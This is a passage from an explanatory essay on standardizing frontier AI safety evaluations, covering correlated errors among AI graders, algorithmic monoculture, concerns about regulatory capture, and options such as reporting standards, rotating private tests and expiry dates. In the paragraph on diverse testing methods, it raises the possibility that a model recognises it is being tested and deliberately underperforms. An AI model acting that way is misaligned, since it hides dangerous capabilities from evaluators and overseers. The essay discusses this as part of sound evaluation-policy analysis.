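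Economists and computer scientists call the wider problem "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. A government could make the same mistake by adopting the best available test because everyone else has.

Using AI graders from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

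Kim and colleagues also used models to grade one another, with the grader's own answers as the key. Graders overrated weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers wrong when those differed from their own. If every laboratory used the same outdated grader this way, they could all understate the abilities of the newest and most dangerous model.

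A different type of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with specialized "decision models" and found that the two made many of the same errors.

The size of the problem is hard to measure. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates depend on what researchers assume independence looks like, and on which models and questions they include. If a question has one tempting wrong answer, two people who have never met may both choose it. So although Kim and colleagues' 60% is good evidence that models' errors overlap, it can't be used as the value of *c* for three biology tests.

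Laboratories can make their findings more independent by using different kinds of evidence, such as a benchmark, an expert-led attack and a trial with novices. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends diverse methods for this kind of testing. But even very different tests can all miss the same capability if the model detects that each one is a test and underperforms in response.

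### Who gains, and where agreement settles

The best-known suspicion about common rules is that leading companies want them to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging" (Fladgate). 李 reports that some people in the industry have the same worry about the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, especially on behalf of open-source developers.

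Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute thinks many of the AI companies' fears are genuine, but notes that cheaper rivals threaten their business (Tom's Hardware, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). A commercial motive doesn't make a proposed rule wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to check the rule.

The roadmap on the OECD's site predicts the opposite, that standard tests would make it easier for new companies to enter the market. Both outcomes are possible. A free public benchmark lets a small developer show that its model is safe without designing its own test. A compulsory test could still be too expensive for a small developer, especially if it tests agents on long tasks.

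The remaining objection is that a common minimum may include only what the least willing party accepts. For example, Anthropic has no cyberattack threshold, and Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's single level roughly matched OpenAI's High but not its Critical. A minimum limited to what all three policies already contain would have no such threshold. If Anthropic accepted the level that the other two share, all three companies would have common safeguards at High but no common duty to stop development at Critical. Basing the minimum on expected harm instead of existing policies would avoid this in principle, but companies and governments would still have to agree on how much harm to allow.

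### Standardizing part of the process

Several proposals would standardize some things now and leave others open. Each deals with some of the objections:

| Objection | Standardize reporting first | Set a common minimum | Rotate private tests | Add expiry dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The science is immature | Mostly answers it | Only where evidence is good | No | Partly |
| Standards age quickly | Mostly answers it | No | Partly | Mostly answers it |
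| Developers train to the test | No | No | Mostly answers it | Partly |
| A common test fails everywhere | Yes | Partly | If institutes keep separate tests | No |
| Large companies gain | Mostly answers it | Partly | No | No, and may make it worse |
| Agreement settles at the lowest level | No | Partly | No | Partly |

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* supports the first approach, recommending a standard way for testers to state and report their claims while keeping a variety of test environments. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) shows what this could involve. A developer that claimed its model refused 99% of jailbreaks would have to supply the jailbreaks, the marking criteria and the exact version of the model. It would have to show the most dangerous material to independent reviewers in confidence. Developers now typically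 withhold the jailbreaks and leave out the criteria.

Reporting rules cost little, don't force anyone to use an immature test, and let developers use different methods, which makes them less likely to all make the same mistakes. But a developer can honestly report a weak test, so these rules don't stop developers from choosing an easy one or set a minimum standard for the least careful.

A common minimum would set a floor for dangerous capability assessments while leaving developers free to add other tests. Those additional tests matter because the shared procedure for measuring the minimum could fail everywhere it is used. The main weakness of a common minimum is that companies may treat it as sufficient. Gaps in the evidence also mean that a minimum for biology would have to wait or rest on judgement.

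Rotating private tests makes it harder for developers to prepare for particular questions. If each institute kept its own set, the tests' errors would be more independent. But scores from different sets aren't directly comparable unless testers reuse some questions or check that the sets are equally hard. Small developers would also have to trust whoever held the questions, particularly if the large companies paid for them.

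Expiry dates can apply to a standard as well as to a test result. If a token budget lapsed after a year unless experts renewed it, removing an outdated number would not require a vote. For test results, Brundage and colleagues prefer conditions to fixed dates, so that a finding lapses when one of its stated assumptions no longer holds. This approach suits models that change every week better than an annual certificate does. The drawback is the cost of repeated testing, which would be harder for a small developer to pay than for Google.
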